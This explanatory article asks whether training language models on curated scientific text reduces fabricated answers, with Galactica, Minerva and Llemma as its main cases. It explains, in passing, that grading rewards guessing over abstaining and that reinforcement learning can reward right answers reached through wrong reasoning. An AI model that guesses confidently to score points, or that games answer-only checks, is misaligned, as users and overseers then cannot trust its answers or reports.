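# Does training on curated scientific text reduce fabrication in language models?

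## What counts as fabrication, and why clean data was expected to prevent it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Their answers are usually fluent whether or not they are right, and some contain things that do not exist. For example, a chatbot asked for a source may give an author, title, journal and year for a paper that does not exist. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical papers. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the team could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. Among the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%.

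One possible cause of fabrication is the text that models learn from. Much of it comes from broad web crawls, which contain rumour, advertising and fiction as well as fact. Several developers have instead trained models on a curated scientific corpus, meaning text selected from papers, textbooks, reference works and databases, partly hoping that cleaner text would reduce fabrication. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how models come to produce false statements.

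### How a model learns and how it answers

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. Training lowers the average of −log *p* over the whole corpus, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Meta trained the model in *Llama 2* (2023) on a corpus of 2 trillion tokens.

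This procedure adjusts the model's weights in the same way whether a sentence is true or false. The text has no labels to distinguish the two, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses.

To answer a question, the model repeats the same prediction step. It takes in the question's tokens and outputs probabilities for the next token. Software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. If the question asks for a citation, the model may produce a surname common in the field, then a plausible year, then title words that suit the topic. Each token can be likely given the ones before it even though the whole string matches no real paper. Researchers call an answer closed-book when the model produces it from its weights alone, with no documents supplied.

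Developers usually keep training a model after pretraining. In continued pretraining, they give an existing general model, called the base model, further next-token training on text from one field, such as medicine. The result is a domain model. A model trained from the start on one field's text is also a domain model, but it has no base model. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and the later stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers an openly documented model, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) both describe this stage, and the second paper lists extension to new domains as one of midtraining's purposes. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples, usually questions or instructions with answers. Post-training covers all the later training that shapes how a model responds, including whether it declines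 to answer, which researchers call abstention.

Meta's engineers used post-training to teach Llama 3 directly to abstain, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They took snippets from the pretraining text, had the model write a factual question about each one, and sampled several answers, which the model then graded against the snippet. Where the answers were consistently informative and wrong, the engineers had the model write a refusal, and they used the resulting data to encourage it to answer only what it knew. The questions came from the pretraining data, so a model can get a fact wrong even when the text it trained on states it correctly.

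### Inventions, myths and slips

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms, dated 2002. DeepSeek gave one about algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one about game playing, from MIT in 2007. None had the right title or year. These answers are examples of fabrication, or confabulation, in which a model states something specific and false that it did not copy from any source.

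A learned falsehood is a false statement that a model repeats because people wrote it down and it was in the training text. For example, when asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 repeated a popular medical myth and answered that they may develop arthritis. The example comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful on these questions, as one would expect if larger models learn their training text better, including its myths.

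The same paper gives an example of another kind of error. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. It had not been taught this product, correctly or incorrectly, but made a mistake in calculating it. The question contains everything needed to work out the answer, whereas a dissertation title can't be worked out from the question asking for it.

A model's fake reference may be invented or copied from a fake already in print. Topaz and colleagues could check for copying because 50 of their 69 passages had been published with a fake reference. The models almost never reproduced those fakes. The titles they gave had a mean similarity of 0.34 to the published fakes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers overlapped in 0.1% of cases. The team notes that this does not establish a mechanism, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models pick up fake references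 from published papers.

Much of the literature uses one word, hallucination, for all of these errors and sometimes for others. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers from five leading conferences with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The narrower term "confabulation" has no settled definition either. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next, as distinct from errors learned from false text. Their example is a model that sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but wrong one. Kim and colleagues apply the term only when no rephrasing or change of settings brings out the right answer, which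 would exclude the sotorasib error. A reported percentage of "hallucinations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the study counted.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The belief that clean data prevents fabrication predates ChatGPT's release in 2022. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, studied small systems that turned a list of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. Up to 40% of the training examples left out facts or added some. When the researchers corrected these mismatches, one system's errors fell from 4.27% of facts to 0.12%. Nearly all of the improvement was in omissions. The share of added facts, the closest thing in the experiment to fabrication, fell from 0.14% to 0.10%. The systems also received the facts as input and did not need to recall any.

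As language models grew larger, researchers paid more attention to whether the training text was true. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) treats gathering academic and specialised text as a primary strategy, on the grounds that such text is typically accurate. Meta's engineers gave the most factual sources extra weight in the Llama 2 corpus to "increase knowledge and dampen hallucinations". In *Galactica* (2022), which introduced Meta's science model of that name, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues contrasted their curated corpus with uncurated text, whose misinformation a model may repeat. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), Li, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft trained a small model almost entirely on synthetic, textbook-like text. They conceded that it still hallucinated and could produce toxic text, but saw improvement "thanks to the absence of web data".

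These hopes bundle together claims that can come apart:

- **Better text.** A corpus with fewer errors should yield a model that makes fewer false statements.
- **Narrower text.** A model that sees far more of one field has more chances to learn each of its facts, and so has fewer gaps to fill with guesses.
- **Documents at answer time.** A search system finds relevant papers and gives them to the model before it answers, a technique called retrieval. The weights can stay as they are, because the model has the source in front of it.

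Better training text very plausibly reduces learned falsehoods, since a model is unlikely to repeat the arthritis myth if its corpus never contained it. The argument is much weaker for fabrication. If no document mentioned the Harvard thesis that DeepSeek attributed to Kalai, deleting bad documents would not have prevented the answer.

Two rival explanations of fabrication do not depend on dirty text. The first is that many facts appear too rarely for a model to learn them. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a model will then make errors even when everything in its corpus is true. The second is that training and grading reward guessing, since a guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none.

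The narrower-text claim and the rare-facts explanation partly overlap, because adding text from a field can make its facts less rare. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on three mental disorders. It invented 6% of its citations on major depression, which has an enormous literature, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which have much smaller ones. The study is small (six reviews, 176 citations, one model), and the disorders differ in both public familiarity and volume of research. Still, the pattern fits a shortage of text better than a shortage of *clean* text, since there is no obvious reason why papers on body dysmorphic disorder would be less accurate than papers on depression.

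### Counting errors and counting guesses

Testing whether scientific text helps requires choosing how to measure wrong answers. The error rate is the share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't give the right one.

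Imagine a general model that faces 100 questions, and the same model after domain training.

| | General model | After domain training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong | 54 | 48 |
| Declined | 6 | 2 |
| Error rate | 54/100 = 54% | 48/100 = 48% |
| Hallucination rate | 54/60 = 90% | 48/50 = 96% |

The domain model answers 50 of the 100 questions correctly, compared with 40 for the general model, and gives six fewer wrong answers. But it is more likely to guess when it does not have the right answer. It declines 2 of the 50 questions it cannot get right, while the general model declines 6 of 60. Accuracy and the tendency to guess can increase together, and a developer who reports only the error rate will not notice the greater tendency to guess.

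Real models can differ far more than this. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right, got 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but its hallucination rate works out to 99%, compared with 33% for the newer one.

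Definitions of the hallucination rate also vary. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for the error rate described above. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions, includes partly correct answers in the denominator, along with wrong answers and abstentions. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81% on this measure. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but guessed much less, with a hallucination rate of 26%.

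Some studies calculate the fabrication rate only over responses where the model answered, and this can reverse a ranking. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated references in 10.2% of all responses, the lowest share, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. It fabricated references in 21.3% of the responses where it offered one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered, had a fabrication rate of 13.0%.

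None of these ratios separates inventions from repeated myths. Both count as wrong on a general question-answering test, so someone has to read the answers to tell them apart.

### What a fair test requires

Developers of scientific and medical models have mostly reported scores on multiple-choice exams, which cannot detect fabrication. The model chooses from answers the examiner wrote, so it cannot invent one. Declining to answer usually earns no points, and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

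*From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical questions from three exam collections, with and without the answer choices. Every model, including the strongest, GPT-5.6 Luna, was significantly less accurate without the choices. The study had to exclude PubMedQA, a popular test of biomedical reading, because its answers are always yes, no or maybe, so hiding the options changes nothing. Some of the drop in such comparisons occurs because open questions are harder. *Healthier LLMs* (2026) cites work by Singh and colleagues in which models' accuracy fell by an average of 39.4% and people's fell by 22.3%. A lower score on open questions also doesn't measure fabrication unless the graders record which failures were abstentions.

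*The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) compared Galactica with another model and concluded that scientific training data can significantly prevent hallucinations in science. But separately built models can differ in size, amount of training and post-training as well as in training text, and any of these differences might explain the result. For example, among the three Qwen3 models that Topaz and colleagues tested, the share of references that named a real paper with a working identifier rose from 0.9% for the smallest to 12.9% for the largest.

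A better design tests a matched pair, a domain model and its own base model, on the same questions. The two share an architecture, a size and an original corpus, which rules out most alternative explanations for a difference between them. Post-training can still confound the comparison. If the base model has learned to decline to answer and the domain model has lost that behavior or never had it, the domain model will have a higher hallucination rate however accurate the added papers were.

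## Galactica: a general-purpose science model trained on 48 million papers

In November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta released Galactica, a family of language models trained almost entirely on scientific text. Earlier scientific language models were mostly small, but the largest Galactica model has 120 billion weights, making it similar in size to the big general models of the time. Meta intended it for all kinds of scientific work, including recalling equations, suggesting references, solving problems and drafting articles. Galactica was the first large test of the idea that training on cleaner text makes a model more truthful.

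### The corpus

Taylor and colleagues asked whether they could build a working language model under "a curated, normative paradigm", in which people decide what belongs in the training text. They compared this with expert systems, older AI programs built to explicit standards of what should go in. Their corpus contained 106 billion tokens, about a twentieth of what Meta later used for Llama 2. Papers made up 83% of the tokens, computer code 7%, reference works such as encyclopedias and textbooks 6.5%, and scientific databases 2%. Only 1% came from a heavily filtered general web crawl.

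Galactica was trained on the full text of only about 8 million of the 48 million papers. For the other 40 million or so, the training data included only abstracts, because the full texts were not open access.

Most of the filters selected text by subject and venue. For papers from the Semantic Scholar search engine, the team excluded whole fields, including psychology, economics, history and philosophy, because of concerns about quality. It also dropped journals whose papers averaged less than about one citation. For part of the web text, staff picked 200 scientific and reference sites by hand. These filters probably removed a lot of nonsense, but none of them tested whether individual statements were true.

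Given the names of 434 well-known equations, the largest Galactica model wrote 68.2% of them correctly, compared with 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 21.4% for BLOOM, an open general model with 176 billion weights. Galactica did worse on high-school biology questions, scoring 69.4% against 80.3% for Chinchilla, a smaller general model. Taylor and colleagues suspect that a corpus made mostly of research papers contains too little basic material.

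### Predicting citations

An in-text reference such as "[14]" does not identify the cited paper on its own. Galactica's developers therefore replaced each reference with the cited paper's title and an author's surname, placed between two special tokens that mark the start and end of the citation. To get a reference from the trained model, a user ends the prompt with the start token, and the model continues with a title.

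Taylor and colleagues tested this in three ways. They gave the model 644 machine-learning methods and datasets and asked for the paper that introduced each one. They did the same with 110 concepts from other fields. Finally, they took 1,869 passages from papers outside the training set, cut each one off just before a citation, and checked whether the model named the cited paper. For comparison, they ran a keyword search engine and a neural one, which matches texts by learned similarity. They had tuned the neural engine on 10 million examples from the corpus.

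| | Machine-learning concepts | Other concepts | Citations in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million weights | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Galactica, 1.3 billion | 18.5% | 45.5% | 15.9% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| Galactica, 30 billion | 44.7% | 66.4% | 31.5% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Keyword search | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| Tuned neural search | 27.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

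Accuracy rises with model size in every column, and the largest model beats both search engines by a wide margin. The models' bias towards heavily cited papers shrinks as they grow, but some remains at 120 billion parameters.

The test counts invented titles and real papers on the wrong subject as the same kind of error. The largest model gave a wrong answer for 48.1% of the machine-learning concepts, but that figure does not show how many were invented. A search engine can return only papers in its index, so its wrong answers are all real papers. Galactica composes a title token by token, so it can produce titles that no one ever wrote. It could therefore be more accurate than the search engines and still produce more fake references.

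### How often the citations were invented

An appendix to the same paper does count invented citations, for a version with 6.7 billion parameters. To decide whether to identify papers by title or by an arbitrary code of letters and digits, the team trained one model each way. It then asked both models for the papers behind 1,705 machine-learning methods and sorted the answers into correct, "hallucinated" and "incorrect". Taylor and colleagues don't explain the difference between the last two labels, but presumably a hallucinated citation matches no known paper and an incorrect one names the wrong real paper.

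| Times the data cite the paper | Titles: correct | Titles: hallucinated | Titles: incorrect | Codes: correct | Codes: hallucinated | Codes: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 31.7% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 94.7% |
| 5–9 | 36.3% | 29.5% | 34.2% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| 25–49 | 53.4% | 8.7% | 37.9% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 56.3% |
| 100–499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 27.1% | 63.5% | 1.0% | 35.4% |
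| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% |

This small side experiment bears more directly on the hypothesis than the paper's main results do. The text was equally clean in every row, yet the share of invented titles fell from 54.5% for papers with a single citation to zero for papers with 500 or more. Inventions also made up a larger share of the title model's errors on rarely cited papers, at 63% for papers with one citation compared with 19% for papers with 25 to 49. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives a mathematical reason to expect errors on facts that occur only once in training, and Badhe et al. (2026) report that models still retain rare knowledge less reliably.

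The format mattered about as much as rarity. Switching from titles to codes cut invented answers for the rarest papers from 54.5% to 3.5%, even though the corpus contained the same papers. Taylor and colleagues attribute the difference to titles being ordinary text. A model can recombine familiar words into a plausible title, but a code has no plausible variants. The codes did not make the model better informed, however. It named the right paper in only 1.8% of these cases, and nearly all of its other answers were real papers unrelated to the request.

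The team chose titles for the released models because titles gave more correct answers. It noted that smaller models were more likely to hallucinate titles, but the appendix has no count of these errors for the 120-billion-parameter version.

### TruthfulQA

Citations test recall of obscure facts. Taylor and colleagues also tested whether Galactica repeated common misconceptions, using the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. The largest Galactica chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT, Meta's open general model with 175 billion weights, and 19% for BLOOM.

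The multiple-choice form usually offers four or five answers, only one of them true, so random guessing would score 20% to 25%. With 817 questions, a score of 26% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Galactica did better than the two general models but hardly better than chance.

Taylor and colleagues inferred that, since they had curated the corpus, data alone does not cause models to struggle with TruthfulQA. That seems right in a narrow sense. The score stayed low even though they had replaced nearly all the usual web text with papers and reference works, so bad web text can't be the whole explanation. But a model could score low for at least two reasons: it learned the myth, or it never learned the truth. TruthfulQA asks about law and finance as well as health, and the Galactica team had deliberately reduced the share of social science in the corpus. The corpus also still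 contained myths, since it included Wikipedia and question-and-answer forums, and any article that debunks a myth has to state it.

One result does favor clean text. Galactica's score rose with size, from 19% for each of the three smallest models to 24% and then 26% for the two largest, whereas Lin and colleagues had found larger models less truthful. A corpus with fewer myths could explain the rise, but so could the many multiple-choice exercises that the team added to the training text, which may have taught the larger models to handle the format.

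Galactica scored about the same as OPT on a second test of misconceptions, 58.0% to 57.5%. In this test, the model has to tell true statements from common misconceptions. It is part of BIG-bench, a large collection of mostly non-scientific tasks.

The corpus seems to have had a clearer effect on stereotypes. The CrowS-Pairs test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences, which an unbiased model would do half the time. Galactica did so 60.5% of the time, and OPT, whose training text included a lot of Reddit, did so 69.5% of the time. Models learn stereotypes, like myths, from what people have written, and here excluding such text plausibly did make the model's output less stereotyped.

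### Three days in public

Meta released the models alongside a website where anyone could try Galactica. According to Analytics India Magazine, every result carried the warning "Outputs may be unreliable. Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." TechTalks' *Three key takeaways from Meta's Galactica AI* (2022) reported that the site also said there were no guarantees of truthful output, even from models trained on high-quality data, and that Galactica worked best on well-cited concepts. In the model card *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, which accompanies the weights and summarizes the model's uses and limits, the developers wrote that training on a high-quality academic corpus "does not prevent" hallucination, especially for less popular and less cited concepts. This warning matches the pattern in their own appendix.

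Users found failures almost immediately. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried a range of requests and wrote that the output was always "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Vice reported that some citations credited real researchers with nonexistent papers and others pointed to nonexistent code repositories. Academics writing about the demo for The Conversation asked Galactica to explain concepts from their own fields. It used the right technical vocabulary but got the details wrong, such as by confusing related algorithms.

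Meta took the site down on November 17, after three days. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained that people could no longer have fun "casually misusing it". TechTalks gave a more measured defense, arguing that Meta's claim that the model could "reason about scientific knowledge" had overshadowed its warnings, and that with suitable guardrails Galactica could still complement tools such as Google Scholar. *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model* attributed part of the hostility to public distrust of Meta and suggested that a less well-known company would have had more leeway.

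A year later Ross Taylor, who led the project, described the launch in an account reproduced by Willison (2023). He said his team of eight was overstretched and had released a pretrained-only model "without checks". One aim was to learn what scientists would ask such a model, but he complained that journalists had "queried it outside its domain". The complaint is partly fair, since many of the published failures came from people trying to break the demo. It does not apply to the Conversation article, whose writers asked technical questions about their own subjects.

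The published examples show that Galactica invented references, but not how often, because critics shared the outputs they found striking and nobody counted the rest.

### Sampling temperature

Taylor later told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the model had cited papers well in testing but tended to "hallucitate" in the demo. Taylor attributed this to the demo's temperature, which the team had raised to 0.7 to get better prose. According to an editorial insertion in the transcript, the change made citations less accurate.

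Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. For every token *i* in its vocabulary, the model first computes a raw score *z*ᵢ. The software then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At *T* = 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Lowering *T* increases the differences between scores, so the software picks the leading token more often, and that token's probability approaches 1 as *T* approaches zero. Raising *T* makes the software more likely to pick other tokens.

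Suppose a title has four uncertain points. At each one, three words could come next, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and only the highest-scoring word belongs to the real title. The last column gives the chance of getting all four right.

| Temperature | Right word | Second word | Third word | Right four times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 77.1% | 18.5% | 4.4% | 35% |
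| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 20% |

A model can usually pick its second-choice word in ordinary prose without harm, because a sentence can continue in many acceptable ways. But a title has only one correct continuation, so a single wrong word can make it fake. These errors would tend to vary between runs, like those Farquhar and colleagues studied.

The explanation is plausible, and it implies that some of the demo's fake references were avoidable. Because a special token marks the start of each citation, the software could have lowered the temperature for titles alone and left it at 0.7 for the prose. But Taylor gave no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Temperature also can't explain every fake reference, because when the most probable title is itself fake, a lower temperature only makes the model produce it more consistently. And Taylor described 0.7 as a setting for the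 demo, so it presumably doesn't account for the invented titles in the appendix.

Taylor also recalled that Galactica sometimes cited a general review paper when it could not identify a specific source. Lambert guessed that this came from the training data, which seems likely, since researchers often cite reviews to support broad statements. Such an answer would count as wrong in the citation tests, but a reader who looked it up would at least find a real paper on the subject.

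### Did Galactica hallucinate less than other models?

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, made a stronger claim in an interview with VentureBeat (2023). The article paraphrases her as saying that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because it was fine-tuned on scientific literature. The article gives no figures, and Meta trained Galactica from scratch rather than fine-tuning it.

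de Wynter, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs*, provide a way to check. They had nine models write 75 texts each, from 15 prompts in each of five categories, and checked the texts by hand. They recorded a factual error when a text made a claim that they could not verify in peer-reviewed or otherwise trustworthy sources, or when it gave a wrong answer to a question. Galactica, in its 30-billion-weight version, had factual errors in 73.3% of its texts, the highest share of all. BLOOM had them in 49.3%, OPT in 48.0% and GPT-4 in 34.7%.

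However, most of the prompts had little to do with science. Galactica did especially badly on these, which included blog topics, famous speeches and the opening lines of novels. When the prompt was the title or opening of a scientific article, its error rate fell to 40.0%, level with BLOOM and GPT-4. OPT had errors in 26.7% of these texts, and LLaMA, the general model Meta released after Galactica, in only 6.7%. For another prompt, "The Alaskan Malamute", Galactica gave the dog the Latin name of the arctic fox and a weight of up to 460 pounds.

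With 15 prompts per category, these percentages represent six, four and one faulty texts, so the ranking within science is unreliable. The comparison with OPT is still useful because de Wynter and colleagues used 30-billion-parameter versions of both models. It shows no sign that training on scientific text reduced factual errors.

Galactica did better on another count in the same study, which covered texts that either contained personal details, such as email addresses, or attributed work or claims to the wrong living person. In the scientific category, most of these cases occurred next to paper titles. Galactica had such problems in three of its 15 scientific texts, compared with seven for OPT, four for BLOOM, two for LLaMA and none for ChatGPT. Of the study's results, this comes closest to supporting Pineau, but it mixes several kinds of problem and the numbers are tiny.

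*The Dawn After the Dark* did report results that favored Galactica on science, so the measurements conflict, and none isolates the effect of the training text. No good evidence supports Pineau's general claim that Galactica hallucinated less than other models. It may still have hallucinated less on scientific topics, but this is unproven.

### What else could explain the results

Besides scientific text, Galactica was trained on 358 million tokens of exercises, including exam questions with answers, summaries and chemistry problems. These made up only 0.3% of the corpus, but some came from the training sets of benchmarks on which Taylor and colleagues later reported scores, such as PubMedQA. They acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the exercises from that of the papers. To do so, they would have had to train another model without the exercises and compare the two.

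Galactica was also trained on its corpus for about four and a quarter passes. Developers often avoided repeating data because earlier research had suggested that it does harm, but Galactica kept improving until the largest version began its fifth pass. Taylor and colleagues suspected that either the quality of the text or the nature of scientific data made this possible, but left the question open. Repetition may itself explain Galactica's performance on citations, because training on a rare title four times gives the model more chances to learn it, whether or not the surrounding text is clean.

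Meta also released Galactica without any post-training to teach it to decline a question, and the citation format made declining harder. When a prompt ends with the marker that opens a citation, the expected continuation is a title, which leaves no natural place for the model to output "I don't know". The Conversation article raised a related worry about the corpus. Published papers lean towards certainty and positive results, and the article suggested that Galactica had learned their confident tone without the accuracy to back it up.

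The Known Unknowns task in BIG-bench tests whether a model will choose "unknown" when a question has no known answer. The largest Galactica model scored 41.3%, compared with 52.2% for OPT and 50.0% for BLOOM. Guessing scores 50%. The task is only a small piece of evidence because it has just 46 questions, and the gap between Galactica and OPT is five answers. Training on scientific text evidently did not teach Galactica to abstain, and the other two models had not learned to either.

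Taylor and colleagues report no comparison between Galactica and a model of the same design and size trained on ordinary web text, so their results don't settle whether training on curated scientific text reduces fabrication. They trained Galactica from scratch, so there is no base model to compare it with either. Later science models built from existing general ones can be compared with their base models.

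## Minerva: mathematical text and wrong reasoning

In June 2022, five months before Meta released Galactica, Google announced Minerva, a language model for mathematics. Google made it by continuing to pretrain PaLM, its general language model, on mathematical papers and web pages. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) compared Minerva with PaLM and sorted a sample of Minerva's errors by type. Mathematics suits this kind of study because a reader can check every line of an answer, even when the final result is correct.

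### The corpus and the gain in accuracy

The corpus contained 38.5 billion tokens. About 21 billion came from papers on the arXiv preprint server and 17.5 billion from web pages with mathematical notation, which the team cleaned while keeping the formulas intact. The team discarded papers that were extremely long or had no section headings but did not check whether individual statements were true. During training, it mixed in 5% general text from PaLM's corpus.

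The main test was MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The last column gives scores for majority voting, a method explained below.

| Weights | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM on MATH, although the PaLM model has more than 60 times as many weights. (The largest Galactica later scored 20.4%.) Practice on similar problems does not explain the gain, because fine-tuning the smallest PaLM on MATH's own training problems raised its score only to 5.6%. Each Minerva model is a PaLM model trained further on mathematical text, so the added text is by far the most likely cause.

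But a MATH score counts only correct final answers. It shows that Minerva solved more problems, not that it invented less.

### What kinds of errors Minerva made

Lewkowycz and colleagues labeled the errors that the 8-billion-parameter Minerva made on 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter version solved.

| Error | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reasoning | 82 | 41% |
| Incorrect calculation | 70 | 35% |
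| Misunderstood question | 22 | 11% |
| Incorrect fact | 16 | 8% |
| Solution too short | 4 | 2% |
| "Hallucinated" mathematical objects | 4 | 2% |
| Other | 3 | 1% |

The team used "hallucinated" for concepts or symbols with no basis in the problem. These cases and the incorrect facts come closest to fabrication. Together they make up 10% of the errors, though even that may overstate how much the model fabricated. In one example of an incorrect fact, the model added a polynomial of degree 3 to one of degree 5 and gave the sum a degree of 8. Adding the degrees is the right rule for *multiplying* polynomials, so the model probably misapplied a real rule. In one "hallucinated" example, it turned the cube root of 4⁵ + 4⁵ + 4⁵ + 4⁵ into the cube root of 4⁵ times the cube root of 1. Nothing in the problem justifies the second factor, but this looks more like botched algebra than a made-up theorem.

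The low share of fabrications does not show that training on mathematical text reduced them. The team did not sort PaLM's errors, so nobody knows whether PaLM fabricated more. School problems also contain most of the information needed to solve them, and the rules they require appear in many textbooks and web pages. If models mainly fabricate facts that are rare in their training text, as Galactica's invented titles suggest, a test like MATH should produce few fabrications whatever the training corpus.

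### Right answers with wrong derivations

A model can also reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning, which is called a false positive. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked the 62-billion-parameter model's answers for these by hand, using 20 questions from each of MATH's five difficulty levels. Among correct answers, the false-positive rate was below 5% at the easiest level, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. The weighted average was 8%.

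Each level had 20 questions, so 30% is at most six answers. But *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend in a newer mathematical model, whose false-positive rate rose across three increasingly difficult tests.

The Minerva team also looked at correct answers that were probably lucky. It sampled 256 solutions to each problem and inspected 25 cases in which only one solution had the right final answer. It reported a false-positive rate of roughly 30% for these cases, although it labeled 10 of the 25 (40%) as false positives.

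### Majority voting

Majority voting raised Minerva's scores without any further training. It works as follows:

1. The software draws many solutions to the same problem, at a temperature high enough that they differ. Minerva's team used 0.6.
2. It extracts the final answer from each solution and treats equivalent forms, such as 1/√3 and √3/3, as the same answer.
3. It returns the answer that the most solutions reached.

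For example, one MATH problem asks for *n* when √400 = √81 + √*n*. Since 20 = 9 + 11, the answer is 121. Suppose a model writes seven solutions, three ending in 121 and the others in 11, 29, 319 and 481. Four of the seven are wrong, but 121 is still chosen as the most common answer because the wrong answers all differ. Lewkowycz and colleagues explain that there are many ways to get a question wrong but very few to get it right.

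Voting fails when the wrong solutions agree. The smaller Minerva mistakenly squared each term separately to get 400 = 81 + *n*, and its most common answer was *n* = 319. All 201 errors in the table above were likewise the most common answers to their problems.

As the number of solutions grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the probability that a single solution gives that answer. Voting therefore converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right. In both of the invented cases below, a single solution is right 30% of the time.

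| | Correct answer | Most common wrong answer | Chance that a vote of 256 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 30% | 5% | nearly 100% |
| Shared error | 30% | 40% | about 3% |

Majority voting can often remove a fabrication that changes from run to run, because the wrong answers are scattered. A learned falsehood usually leads to the same wrong answer across runs, so sampling more solutions only makes that answer more likely to win the vote. Voting also ignores the derivation, so it can't separate sound solutions from false positives, which reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

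### Llemma, the open replication

Google did not release Minerva or its corpus. In *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the approach with publicly released models and data. They continued pretraining Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 trained further on computer code, on their own 55-billion-token corpus, Proof-Pile-2. It contains 29 billion tokens of papers, 15 billion of mathematical web pages and 11 billion of code. On MATH, the model with 7 billion weights improved from 4.5% to 18.0%, and the one with 34 billion from 12.2% to 25.0%.

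The gain in accuracy also appears in a second set of matched pairs. However, Azerbayev and colleagues did not sort the errors by type, and at least some of the gain had little to do with mathematical knowledge. The smaller Code Llama scored 9.4% on multiple-choice questions from the SAT, compared with 53.1% for Llemma. Code Llama's score was well below the 25% expected from guessing, largely because it often failed to finish with a valid answer.

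It is also unclear whether papers were the most useful ingredient. In short trial runs, the model that best predicted MATH's training problems and solutions was trained on twice as much web text as papers, although other mixtures did almost as well. The web text also contained errors. Azerbayev and colleagues inspected 100 matches between test problems and web pages in the corpus, and in nine of them the page had a missing or incorrect answer.

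### Rewarding the answer or the reasoning

Since Minerva, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes solutions, and software rewards those with the correct final answer, even if the derivation is wrong. Training then adjusts the weights to make similar solutions more likely.

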